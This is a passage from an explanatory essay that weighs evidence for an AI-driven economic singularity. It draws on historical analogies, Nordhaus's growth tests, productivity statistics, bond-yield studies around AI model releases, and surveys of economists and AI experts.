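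A firm counts as an adopter whether one employee uses AI or all of them do. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) describes the use of AI as "wide but shallow".

### Electric motors

Slow results do not prove that a technology is weak. The economic historian Paul David made this point in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had not raised productivity. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. Electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and they did not pass half until around 1920.

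In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned every machine through shafts and belts. Owners packed the machines around the shafts, often on several floors. At first many replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then spread out on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But that usually required a new building, and owners had no reason to abandon an old one that still made money. David linked about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

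He and his colleagues found a similar pattern in their software company. AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022. In older ones the increase was only 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. The old code resembles the multi-storey factory, but the newer collections also use more modern programming languages, which may help AI.

The comparison with electricity explains why a boom might come late, but it can't show that one is coming. David chose a technology that was already known to have succeeded. When the gains from electricity arrived, they gave American manufacturing one very good decade, which is much less than a singularity.

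### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, proposes another reason for delay. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to redesign work and retrain staff. Economists would call these changes an investment because they pay off later, but national accounts mostly do not count them as output.

Suppose 100 employees make 100 units a year. In the first year of a new technology, ten of them stop making things and reorganise the firm. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although the ten were doing valuable work. The next year all 100 return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28 per cent, but output is only 15 per cent higher than before the technology arrived. A graph of productivity over this period is shaped roughly like a J, with a dip followed by a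 rise above the old level.

The hidden investment was substantial for computers. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred its size from how much more investors would pay for firms with a lot of computing equipment than the equipment had cost. They concluded that by 2017 American productivity was about 16 per cent higher than the official figures implied. Spread over 30 years, the difference would be half a percentage point a year.

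*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by McElheran and colleagues, provides some direct evidence for the dip with AI. American manufacturers that adopted AI tended to become less productive at first, but later did better. Most of that AI was older than today's chatbots and agents.

The J-curve theory is hard to refute, since poor figures can come before either a boom or a permanent disappointment. A J-curve could easily hide a few tenths of a percentage point of growth, but it could not hide explosive growth for long. For the accounts to understate growth by 3 percentage points every year, uncounted investment would have to rise by 3 per cent of output every year. In the United States, that means about $900 billion of extra reorganisation in the first year, twice that in the second, and so on. Even the first year's sum is more than the four largest technology investors plan to spend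 in 2026, and the accounts already count most of what they build.

### Whether AI can install itself

Technologists reply that AI needs no new buildings and can do part of the reorganising itself, so the delays should be shorter. People have adopted it quickly. Bick, Blandin and Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that almost 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used it within two years of ChatGPT's release, about twice the share that used the internet at a comparable stage. Firms have adopted AI more slowly. If the Census share keeps rising by 4 points every eight months, half of all firms will use AI in a little under five years. That would be much faster than factories adopted electric motors, but factories had to buy their motors, while the Census counts firms that use only a free chatbot.

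The best evidence that AI can help with its own adoption comes from the company with the doubling target. When AI produced more code than people could check, managers handed most of the checking to AI within months, and work continued. Demirer and colleagues' figures also suggest that the later bottlenecks are easing. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30 per cent.

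Both examples come from software, where AI is strongest and a computer can test much of the result. Even there, a developer needed about nine months of practice to double their output. The old code was still much harder to work on than the new code, even with AI, and most banks, hospitals and government offices run on old systems.

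## National growth statistics and Nordhaus's tests

An economic singularity would eventually have to appear in national statistics, because they measure the output of whole economies. Estimates of world output over thousands of years show growth speeding up, but growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady for the past 150 years.

### Ten thousand years of growth

Davidson cites rough estimates that, ten thousand years ago, the world economy took about 3,000 years to double. It now takes 20 to 30 years. In 1993 Michael Kremer looked for evidence of the feedback loop between ideas and population that Davidson thinks AI could restore. If the loop drove growth, places with more people should have advanced faster. Kremer tested this on five regions that rising seas had cut off from one another by about 10,000 BC: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island.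 Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population. There are 120 ways to rank five regions, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But the bigger regions also had more plants and animals to domesticate, which could also explain the ranking.

If a quantity's growth rate keeps rising as the quantity gets larger, its curve reaches infinity at a fixed date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and announced, as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, now a few weeks away. As Open Philanthropy notes, population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

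Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a similar curve, with random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the median case, output becomes infinite in 2047. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the fit gives an even chance of 30 per cent growth by 2043. Roodman calls the near-certainty of an explosion implausible. When he adds natural resources that the economy can use up, output no longer becomes infinite and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run.

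The 2047 date also requires growth to return quickly to the historical curve. Roodman estimates the exponent *e* in the earlier finite-time formula at about 0.55. With that exponent and without random shocks, output would reach infinity in 2047 only if growth had been about 6.5 per cent in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Starting from 3 per cent growth gives a date of about 2080. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* argues that slow periods tend to last, so the recent decades of relative stagnation should push Roodman's date back by at least 20 to 40 years.

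The economist Robin Hanson (2000) asked whether long-run growth could justify the high share prices of the time. He divided history into eras of hunting, farming and industry, with the economy in each growing roughly a hundred times as fast as in the one before. This pattern, which included only two transitions, weakly suggested to him that a new era might begin within a century, with an economy that doubles in days.

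### Weak data and a broken link

Most of the early figures are close to guesses. Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative source. He found that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as growth that was always accelerating. Roodman replied that the exact shape of the curve matters little, because any exponent above zero leads to infinity. His mathematics is correct, but a curve fitted to a one-off change would also have a positive exponent, so the exponent can't show which of them is right.

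Growth in the richest countries has also stayed steady since falling birth rates broke the feedback loop around 1880. American output per person has risen by about 1.9 per cent a year since 1870, making Americans about 18 times as rich. Davidson argues that this steadiness, which the theory predicts, doesn't rule out another acceleration. Growth slowed for about a thousand years after 1 AD before speeding up again. If AI workers are now restoring the loop, recent data are a better place to look for evidence than ancient population estimates.

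### Nordhaus's two routes

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, proposed tests for whether a singularity is approaching. He published them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which he had been circulating in draft since 2015. The figures below come from the 2015 and 2017 drafts. Nordhaus starts from the premise that nobody can live on computation alone, so cheap information transforms an economy only if people can substitute it for other things, either in what they buy or in how they produce goods and services.

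On the demand side, suppose consumers buy information, which gets cheaper quickly, and handicrafts, which do not. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, consumers spend a growing share of their money on information, and total growth rises towards that industry's growth rate. Total growth can't exceed that rate, so this route leads to fast growth but not to a singularity. The rise is also slow. In Nordhaus's example, computers take 2 per cent of spending, their relative price falls by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. After a decade, their share is 2.6 per cent and annual growth is only 0.06 percentage points higher.

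Nordhaus tested this route on up to 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In a smaller group of well-measured industries, petrol accounted for most of the effect. Information technology as a whole gained share even though its prices fell.

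The supply-side route can lead to a singularity. Firms produce with labour and information capital, meaning computers, software and similar equipment. Let *K* be the amount of that capital, *A* its quality, and *a* capital's share of income:

growth of output = *a* × (growth of *A* + growth of *K*) + (1 − *a*) × growth of labour

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, firms keep replacing workers with improving machines and *a* rises towards 1. Output is then proportional to *A* × *K*. Since *A* keeps rising, each machine produces more every year, and an economy that saves a constant share of its output can add machines at an ever faster rate. The growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date, which Aghion and colleagues would call a Type I explosion. If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share shrinks towards zero and output eventually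 grows only as fast as the workforce.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200 per cent a year, even though workers receive a vanishing share of income. Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. So Nordhaus's singularity does not require an intelligence explosion.

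### The six tests

The 2017 draft compares American data with six signs that the supply-side model predicts. Nordhaus defines a singularity as the moment when growth passes 20 per cent a year. In his simulation, that happens around the time capital's share of income passes 80 per cent.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous | |
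| Rising productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | |
| Rising share of capital in income | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Ratio fell slowly from 1960 | Negative | |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising slowly | Positive | More than a century away |
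| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative | |

The 2015 draft included two other signs, and both were negative. The price of capital goods relative to wages should have been falling faster, but its yearly decline slowed from 1.5 per cent in the 1990s to 0.5 per cent in 2000–12. Wage growth should have risen, but it also slowed.

Neither positive result is strong. Nordhaus says that housing or measurement errors may explain part of the rise in capital's share. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6 per cent of private capital in 1960 to 10.1 per cent in 2012, a pace at which they would reach 80 per cent around 2150. Information-processing equipment alone made up a smaller share of private capital in 2012 than in 1990.

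The projected dates are much less reliable than the finding that no singularity was under way when Nordhaus wrote. He extended past trends, but his own model implies that the speed of change depends heavily on the elasticity, which AI could alter. In the standard version of such a model, the ratio of capital's share to labour's is proportional to:

(*A* × *K* / labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here *σ* is the elasticity. Raising capital's share of income from 40 to 80 per cent means raising the ratio of capital's share to labour's sixfold. That requires quality-adjusted capital per worker to rise nearly 7,800-fold if the elasticity is 1.25, but only 36-fold if it is 2. Nordhaus's dates are therefore reasonable only if future machines replace people no more easily than the machines of 1960 to 2015 did. Technologists and economists disagree about whether future machines will replace people more easily.

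### Stanford's monthly update

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of the six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It drops the elasticity and hidden productivity tests because timely estimates are hard to obtain, and the ratio of capital to output because in theory it could move either way. Firms might accumulate machines before output responds, raising the ratio, but each machine should later produce more, which would lower it.

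The lab added other indicators to make twelve. One of the more original traces each dollar spent on a product through its whole supply chain and asks how much ends up with owners of capital. A figure of 100 per cent would mean that machines were making the product, and the machines that make it, without people. This is close to a direct test for the self-replicating production that explosive growth requires. The results for 1 July 2026 were:

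| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment; software relative to research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; capital's supply-chain share in electronics, and the highest such share in any industry |

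Half of the indicators therefore give some support to a transformation, but that count overstates the evidence. The lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, then asks how unusual recent values would be if the series had stopped trending in 2010. A series that just keeps rising as before can therefore count as strong evidence. According to the lab's notes, both "strong" indicators are continuing their historical upward trends. The measures closest to growth are all neutral, and the lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". In an earlier edition, real interest rates were also neutral.

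Energy use is a useful additional measure because it doesn't depend on putting a price on AI. The economist Diane Coyle, writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), recommends watching the inputs to AI, particularly energy, and changes in the labour market.

### Productivity since 2023

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth then rose to about 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, so people who expect an AI boom often cite his remark as a warning against impatience. But growth later fell back to about 1.5 per cent. Computers had raised it for only about a decade, as electric motors had in the 1920s.

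Productivity growth has sped up again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first reported that American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. In March the bureau raised this to 5.2 per cent because it had lowered its estimate of hours worked and left its estimate of output unchanged. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* warns that quarterly figures swing widely, and the first estimate of growth over the full year to that quarter was only 1.9 per cent. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.8 per cent in the fourth quarter and by an average of 2.2 per cent in 2025, according to the bureau's release, carried in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculates that growth has averaged 2.7 per cent a year since the start of 2023.

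Europe has had no comparable improvement. Euro-area output per worker rose by less than 1 per cent in 2025. In November 2025 Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, cut its estimate of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent a year. British figures are unusually uncertain because too few people answer the official labour survey. European firms can buy the same AI models as American ones, so either they use them much less or something else explains most of the American lead.

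The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* links the rise in American productivity to heavy business investment in AI. But building a data centre adds to output even if using it never makes anyone more productive. AllMind's *Is AI really boosting US economic growth?* summarises an analysis by the research firm Capital Economics, which found that hardware, software and data processing contributed about 0.9 percentage points to American growth in the first half of 2025. Much of the hardware was imported, and imports don't count towards GDP, so the net contribution was smaller. Capital Economics found little sign of AI-led productivity gains in the main services outside the technology industries.

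People also seem to do too little work with AI to explain the whole rise. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that only 5.7 per cent of American working hours involved generative AI by mid-2025. If productivity grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster than its earlier rate of 1.5 per cent, it was about 3 per cent higher after two and a half years than it would otherwise have been. To account for all of that, AI would have had to raise output by about half in the hours when people used it. A gain of 15 per cent, as in the customer-support study, would account for a little over a quarter of the rise. The rise also began in early 2023, when few people used generative AI at work.

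AI use has grown since mid-2025, so its contribution in 2026 is probably larger. But even if AI caused the entire rise, productivity growth of 2.7 per cent would be below the rate during the computer boom.

### What GDP misses

GDP omits most of what people do for themselves. If someone drafts a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, GDP falls by $500, although the person still has a will. GDP also counts free services at their price, which is zero. When a product improves but its price stays the same, statisticians have to estimate how much better it is. If they underestimate the improvement, they overstate inflation and understate growth.

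Nordhaus considered whether such errors could be hiding rapid growth. He noted that businesses bought 77 per cent of information technology in 2002. If statisticians undervalue a program that helps an airline use its aircraft better, the gain still appears in the airline's productivity. The errors therefore matter mostly for consumer purchases of information technology, which came to about 2.5 per cent of GDP. If official figures understated productivity growth in those products by 10 points a year, which he considered an upper bound, they would understate total growth by 0.25 points. Nordhaus wrote 0.025, apparently misplacing the decimal point.

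His estimate for free internet services needs a similar correction. He assumed that 245 million adults spent an hour and a half a day online, a third of it for personal purposes, and that each personal hour was worth $9 more than whatever it replaced. He gave the total as $135 billion a year, but his assumptions imply about $400 billion, or 2.2 per cent of GDP in 2015. If that value built up over 20 years, official growth was about 0.1 points a year too low. With both corrections, the errors in official growth are large enough to matter to a central bank but far too small to hide a singularity.

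Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans benefits worth $97 billion in 2024 beyond what they paid for it, or about 0.3 per cent of GDP. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, which continues to measure this benefit, found that the value users placed on generative AI rose over eight months, then fell slightly between March and July 2026.

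Adding such benefits to GDP would not necessarily make recent growth look faster than past growth. Nordhaus points out that GDP also left out most of the value of antibiotics, indoor plumbing and electric light. There is also no obvious place to stop adding benefits, since the full value of drinking water to someone who would die without it is unlimited.

If the American economy were growing by 30 per cent a year while official statistics showed 2 per cent, the statistics would be missing more than $8 trillion of output in the first year. Free services could in principle be worth that much, but somebody would still have to buy the chips and electricity to run them. In July 2026 American electricity generation was growing only slightly faster than its historical average, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

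## Market prices, expert surveys and bets

Investors who lend money for decades have to guess how much the economy will grow. Long-term interest rates should therefore contain some information about whether they expect an economic singularity, unlike official statistics, which only record past growth.

### Why expecting to be rich raises interest rates

An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. People who expect to be much richer in ten years therefore have little reason to save for that time and a good reason to borrow against their future income. If most people behaved this way, real interest rates (the rates left after subtracting inflation) would have to rise until enough people were willing to lend. People who expected to be dead would also stop saving, with the same result. Economists write the relationship as:

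r = d + k × g

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *d* is impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *k* measures how much people dislike having a lower standard of living in some years than in others. If *d* is 1 per cent and *k* is 1, expected growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and 10 per cent growth gives 11 per cent. A risk of death adds to *d*, so a 1 per cent yearly risk of human extinction would raise the rate by about one percentage point.

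Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this reasoning to infer what investors believed about AI. Because real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. In a longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they define transformative AI as AI that pushes world growth above 30 per cent a year or causes human extinction. With *k* at 1, growth of 30 per cent would mean a real interest rate of 31 per cent. Economists usually put *k* between 0.5 and 5, so a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 per cent could add 4 to 40 percentage points to the rate.

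Earlier studies had often found only a weak link between growth and real rates, or even a negative one. Chow and colleagues attribute this to those studies estimating expected inflation by extrapolating from past inflation. They instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. They also subtracted professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries from the yields on ordinary bonds. With both methods, higher expected growth went with higher real rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real yields also tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

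This evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. The American data begin in 1999, so they contain only one non-overlapping 20-year period. Chow and colleagues also left out cases where a country's expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though most of their results held when they included those cases. Nobody has observed how bond markets behave when investors expect growth of 30 per cent.

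The formula also fails if an extra dollar does not become less valuable as people get richer. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Philip Trammell has shown that new products can keep money valuable however rich people become. For example, someone who expects to be able to buy decades of extra healthy life in 2045 has a strong reason to save. Expected growth might then leave interest rates unchanged, although expected extinction would still raise them.

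### What a low rate rules out

Thirty-year American inflation-linked bonds yielded about 2.5 per cent in the second half of 2025, up from about 1.5 per cent at the start of 2023. The formula gives a yield of 2.5 per cent for ordinary growth of 1.5 per cent. The Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were still not reflected in interest rates.

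But a low yield is weaker evidence against a boom than it seems. Suppose investors think the economy will either grow by 2 per cent a year for 30 years, or grow by 2 per cent a year for 20 years and then by 30 per cent a year for ten. In the boom, people end up about 20 times as rich as they are today, so a dollar from a bond is worth very little to them. Without a boom, the dollar is worth as much as usual. Investors who think the two outcomes equally likely will therefore pay about half the usual price for a 30-year bond, which adds only about two percentage points to its yield. The table uses the same values of *d* and *k* as before.

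| Chance of the boom | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

Present yields strongly suggest that investors do not consider explosive growth nearly certain, but they are only weak evidence against investors seeing a 10 or 20 per cent chance of it, because government borrowing and central bank decisions can easily move yields by half a point. The one-point rise in yields since early 2023 is large enough to be consistent with a chance of more than 25 per cent, but heavier government borrowing could also explain it.

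Prices may also be slow to reflect what a few well-informed people believe. An investor who expects yields to rise can borrow long-term bonds, sell them and buy them back later at a lower price. If the 30-year yield rose from 2.5 to 5 per cent, the price of a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would fall by about half. The investor could profit as soon as other investors changed their minds, without waiting 30 years. But that might take ten years, and few fund managers would keep their clients through ten years of losses. The winnings would also be of little use if they arrived when everyone was already rich or nobody was alive to spend them.

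### Bond yields around AI releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked instead at how yields changed when new information about AI arrived. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors expected AI to bring either rapid growth or extinction, impressive releases should have raised long-term yields.

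In fact yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted at least six weeks after the release. It usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside experts often get to try models early.

Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news from bad using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The site's median date for general AI moved closer after 17 of the releases and further away after 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that brought the date closer.

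To check that this was not luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with dates drawn at random from the same years. The random dates produced a change as large as the one around the 17 good-news releases less than 1 per cent of the time using 15 trading days on either side, and 4 per cent using 30. A stricter test, which allows for the possibility that one company's release affects the timing of another's, gave 3 and 12 per cent. More than half the dates are in 2025, so many of the periods overlap. Leaving out certain groups of two or three dates also makes the result statistically insignificant. The paper's first version, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell.

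Taken literally, the formula implies that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points after each release. If these effects added up, 30 releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is most of the growth Americans normally expect. It's hard to believe that investors became that gloomy while enthusiasm about AI was high. The alternative reading, that each release lowered the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points, is no easier to believe.

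### Unequal gains and share prices

A more plausible explanation is that investors expect the gains from AI to go to relatively few people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which AI automates most human work and economic growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that good news about AI makes shareholders richer, while the households whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Those households want to save more, so the interest rate falls even though the economy is booming.

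This objection is serious because it reverses the test's prediction. If Maresca is right, real rates can be low even when investors expect double-digit growth. However, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had reached the opposite result a year earlier. In that model, a household's wealth when the technology arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, so households compete to build wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates substantially. The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about who will own the machines, and nobody yet knows who will.

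*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Dan Björkegren, reports that yields fell after companies released models that they kept on their own computers, but rose after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Investors may have expected freely available AI to spread the gains more widely, though the difference could have other causes. Andrews and Farboodi mention another possibility, that faster growth would help the American government repay its debts and so make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

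Share prices are harder to interpret as a sign that investors expect a boom. If we ignore risk and assume that dividends grow as fast as the economy, a share is worth about 1/(*r* − *g*) times its yearly dividend. With *k* at 1 and *d* at 1 per cent, *r* − *g* is always 1 per cent, so shares cost 100 times their dividend whether the economy grows by 2 per cent or by 10. With *k* at 2, the same increase in growth lowers the price from 33 times the dividend to 9, because investors discount future profits more heavily. A threat of extinction would also lower share prices.

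High prices for AI companies may also reflect profits that investors expect those companies to take from other firms. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, neither the American stock market as a whole nor the shares of the chip maker Nvidia moved systematically around AI releases. They also cite a 2026 paper in which Wachter and Wachter argue that technology companies' enormous investment implies high expected growth, with great uncertainty. That investment reflects the expectations, or hopes, of the companies' managers rather than those of savers.

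### What 560 people forecast for the American economy

Researchers can avoid these problems by surveying people directly. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. The survey took about eight hours on average.

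Respondents considered three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and a robot can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, laboratories run partly by themselves, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
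- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not firms were using it. Economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. Both they and the AI experts put the chance of at least moderate progress at slightly over 60 per cent.

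Even so, they expected ordinary growth. The table gives each group's median forecasts of yearly GDP growth, one taking everything into account and one assuming rapid AI progress.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
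| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

A forecast of 2.5 per cent is slightly optimistic, since eight of nine forecasts for 2025–29 from governments, banks and other institutions were around 2 per cent. In the rapid scenario, economists expected the American economy to be 25 per cent larger in 2050 than they otherwise thought. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62 to 55 per cent, with AI responsible for roughly half of the drop, or 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80 per cent of all wealth, up from 71 per cent in 2023.

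The economists most often cited the slow spread of earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, to explain their modest forecasts. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, adds that several doubted any rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to make major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

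The median forecasts came with a lot of uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave an 80 per cent chance that growth in 2045–49 would be between 1 and 7 per cent. The AI experts as a group gave at least a one-in-ten chance of growth reaching 10 per cent or more in the same scenario.

The survey also asked about only two five-year periods. A boom from 2031 to 2044 would fall between them, so a forecast of 3.5 per cent for the late 2040s doesn't rule out much faster growth in the 2030s. The rapid forecasts for 2025–29 are even less informative, because AI need not reach the abilities described until the end of 2030.

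The sample of economists has weaknesses too. Only about 3 per cent of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. The institute's summary describes the 69 as "leading economists", but only two came from the group of well-known names, and 37 per cent had published in one of the five most prestigious journals. Weighting the answers to resemble everyone invited barely changed the growth forecasts, but it could not correct for any difference in opinion between people willing to spend eight hours on such a survey and those who were not.

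The most important finding by Karger and colleagues is that the experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had argued instead that forecasters mostly agree about economics and disagree about whether very capable AI will arrive. If Karger and colleagues are right, further progress in AI will not by itself settle the argument about growth. But respondents may find it hard to imagine a world they consider unlikely, and their answers about it may stay too close to the historical figures that the survey showed them.

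### Dates for human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks a regular panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. It counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In the June 2026 results, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress, so these dates may well be too late.

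Other surveys show that such dates can change quickly. In 2022 the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2059. When the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers in 2023, the median was 2047. Yet the same researchers' median date for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The 69-year gap between these answers suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

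AI Impacts also described an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. About half the researchers thought the argument for it had at least an even chance of being broadly correct, so the idea has support beyond a few company leaders. But AI Impacts asked about a scenario in which AI was already doing nearly all the research, and building AI systems doesn't give researchers special knowledge of how fast technology as a whole could improve.

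Economists have generally expected human-level AI later than AI researchers have. In one survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median forecast was before 2050 among AI researchers and after 2070 among economists. In another survey, from 2023, 64 per cent of European economists chose the option that AI would raise world growth to between 4 and 6 per cent over the next decade. Many of them commented that they expected a smaller effect, so the result partly reflects the lack of a more modest option.

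### Economists and insiders

In Cunningham's collection of published forecasts, most economists expect much less extra growth than the heads of AI companies do. If we take the middle of each range, the median of his 14 entries is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Dario Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 per cent growth would require at least 8 extra points.

The low forecasts are not independent. Those from the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank use Acemoglu's method. The IMF and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, also reuse his computer-vision figure of 23 per cent for the share of tasks worth automating. If that figure is wrong for today's AI agents, the forecasts that use it will be wrong too. The forecasts are also narrow in scope. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, leaves out robots, and Penn Wharton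 leaves out new products.

Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI companies generalise from their own work, where AI has already changed almost everything. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth models. A company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres does benefit financially when investors expect a boom. But that doesn't make the claims false, and people in AI companies have often been right about how fast AI would improve.

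Economists have blind spots too. Many rely on experiments with AI tools that are now two or three years old. They also have an incentive to be cautious, because an economist who forecasts 2.5 per cent growth and misses a boom will be wrong along with nearly all their colleagues, while one who wrongly forecasts 15 per cent will look foolish alone. But for more than a century, a forecast of about 2 per cent growth in American output per person has been more accurate than most predictions of a new era.

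Karger and colleagues' results complicate the idea of two opposing camps. Half of the AI experts they surveyed work in the industry, and the experts' median forecast for the late 2040s was only 3 per cent. Unless the 27 industry employees who replied were unusually cautious, double-digit forecasts are the view of some prominent leaders rather than of their employees.

### Bets on explosive growth

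People who bet on their opinions lose money if they are wrong, and both sides must agree on what would count as being right. The economist Bryan Caplan bet early against explosive growth in world output. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, on Bet On It, he argues that the greatest obstacles are political, since builders can wait ten years for permits, and that no machine could persuade every regulator to give up its rules.

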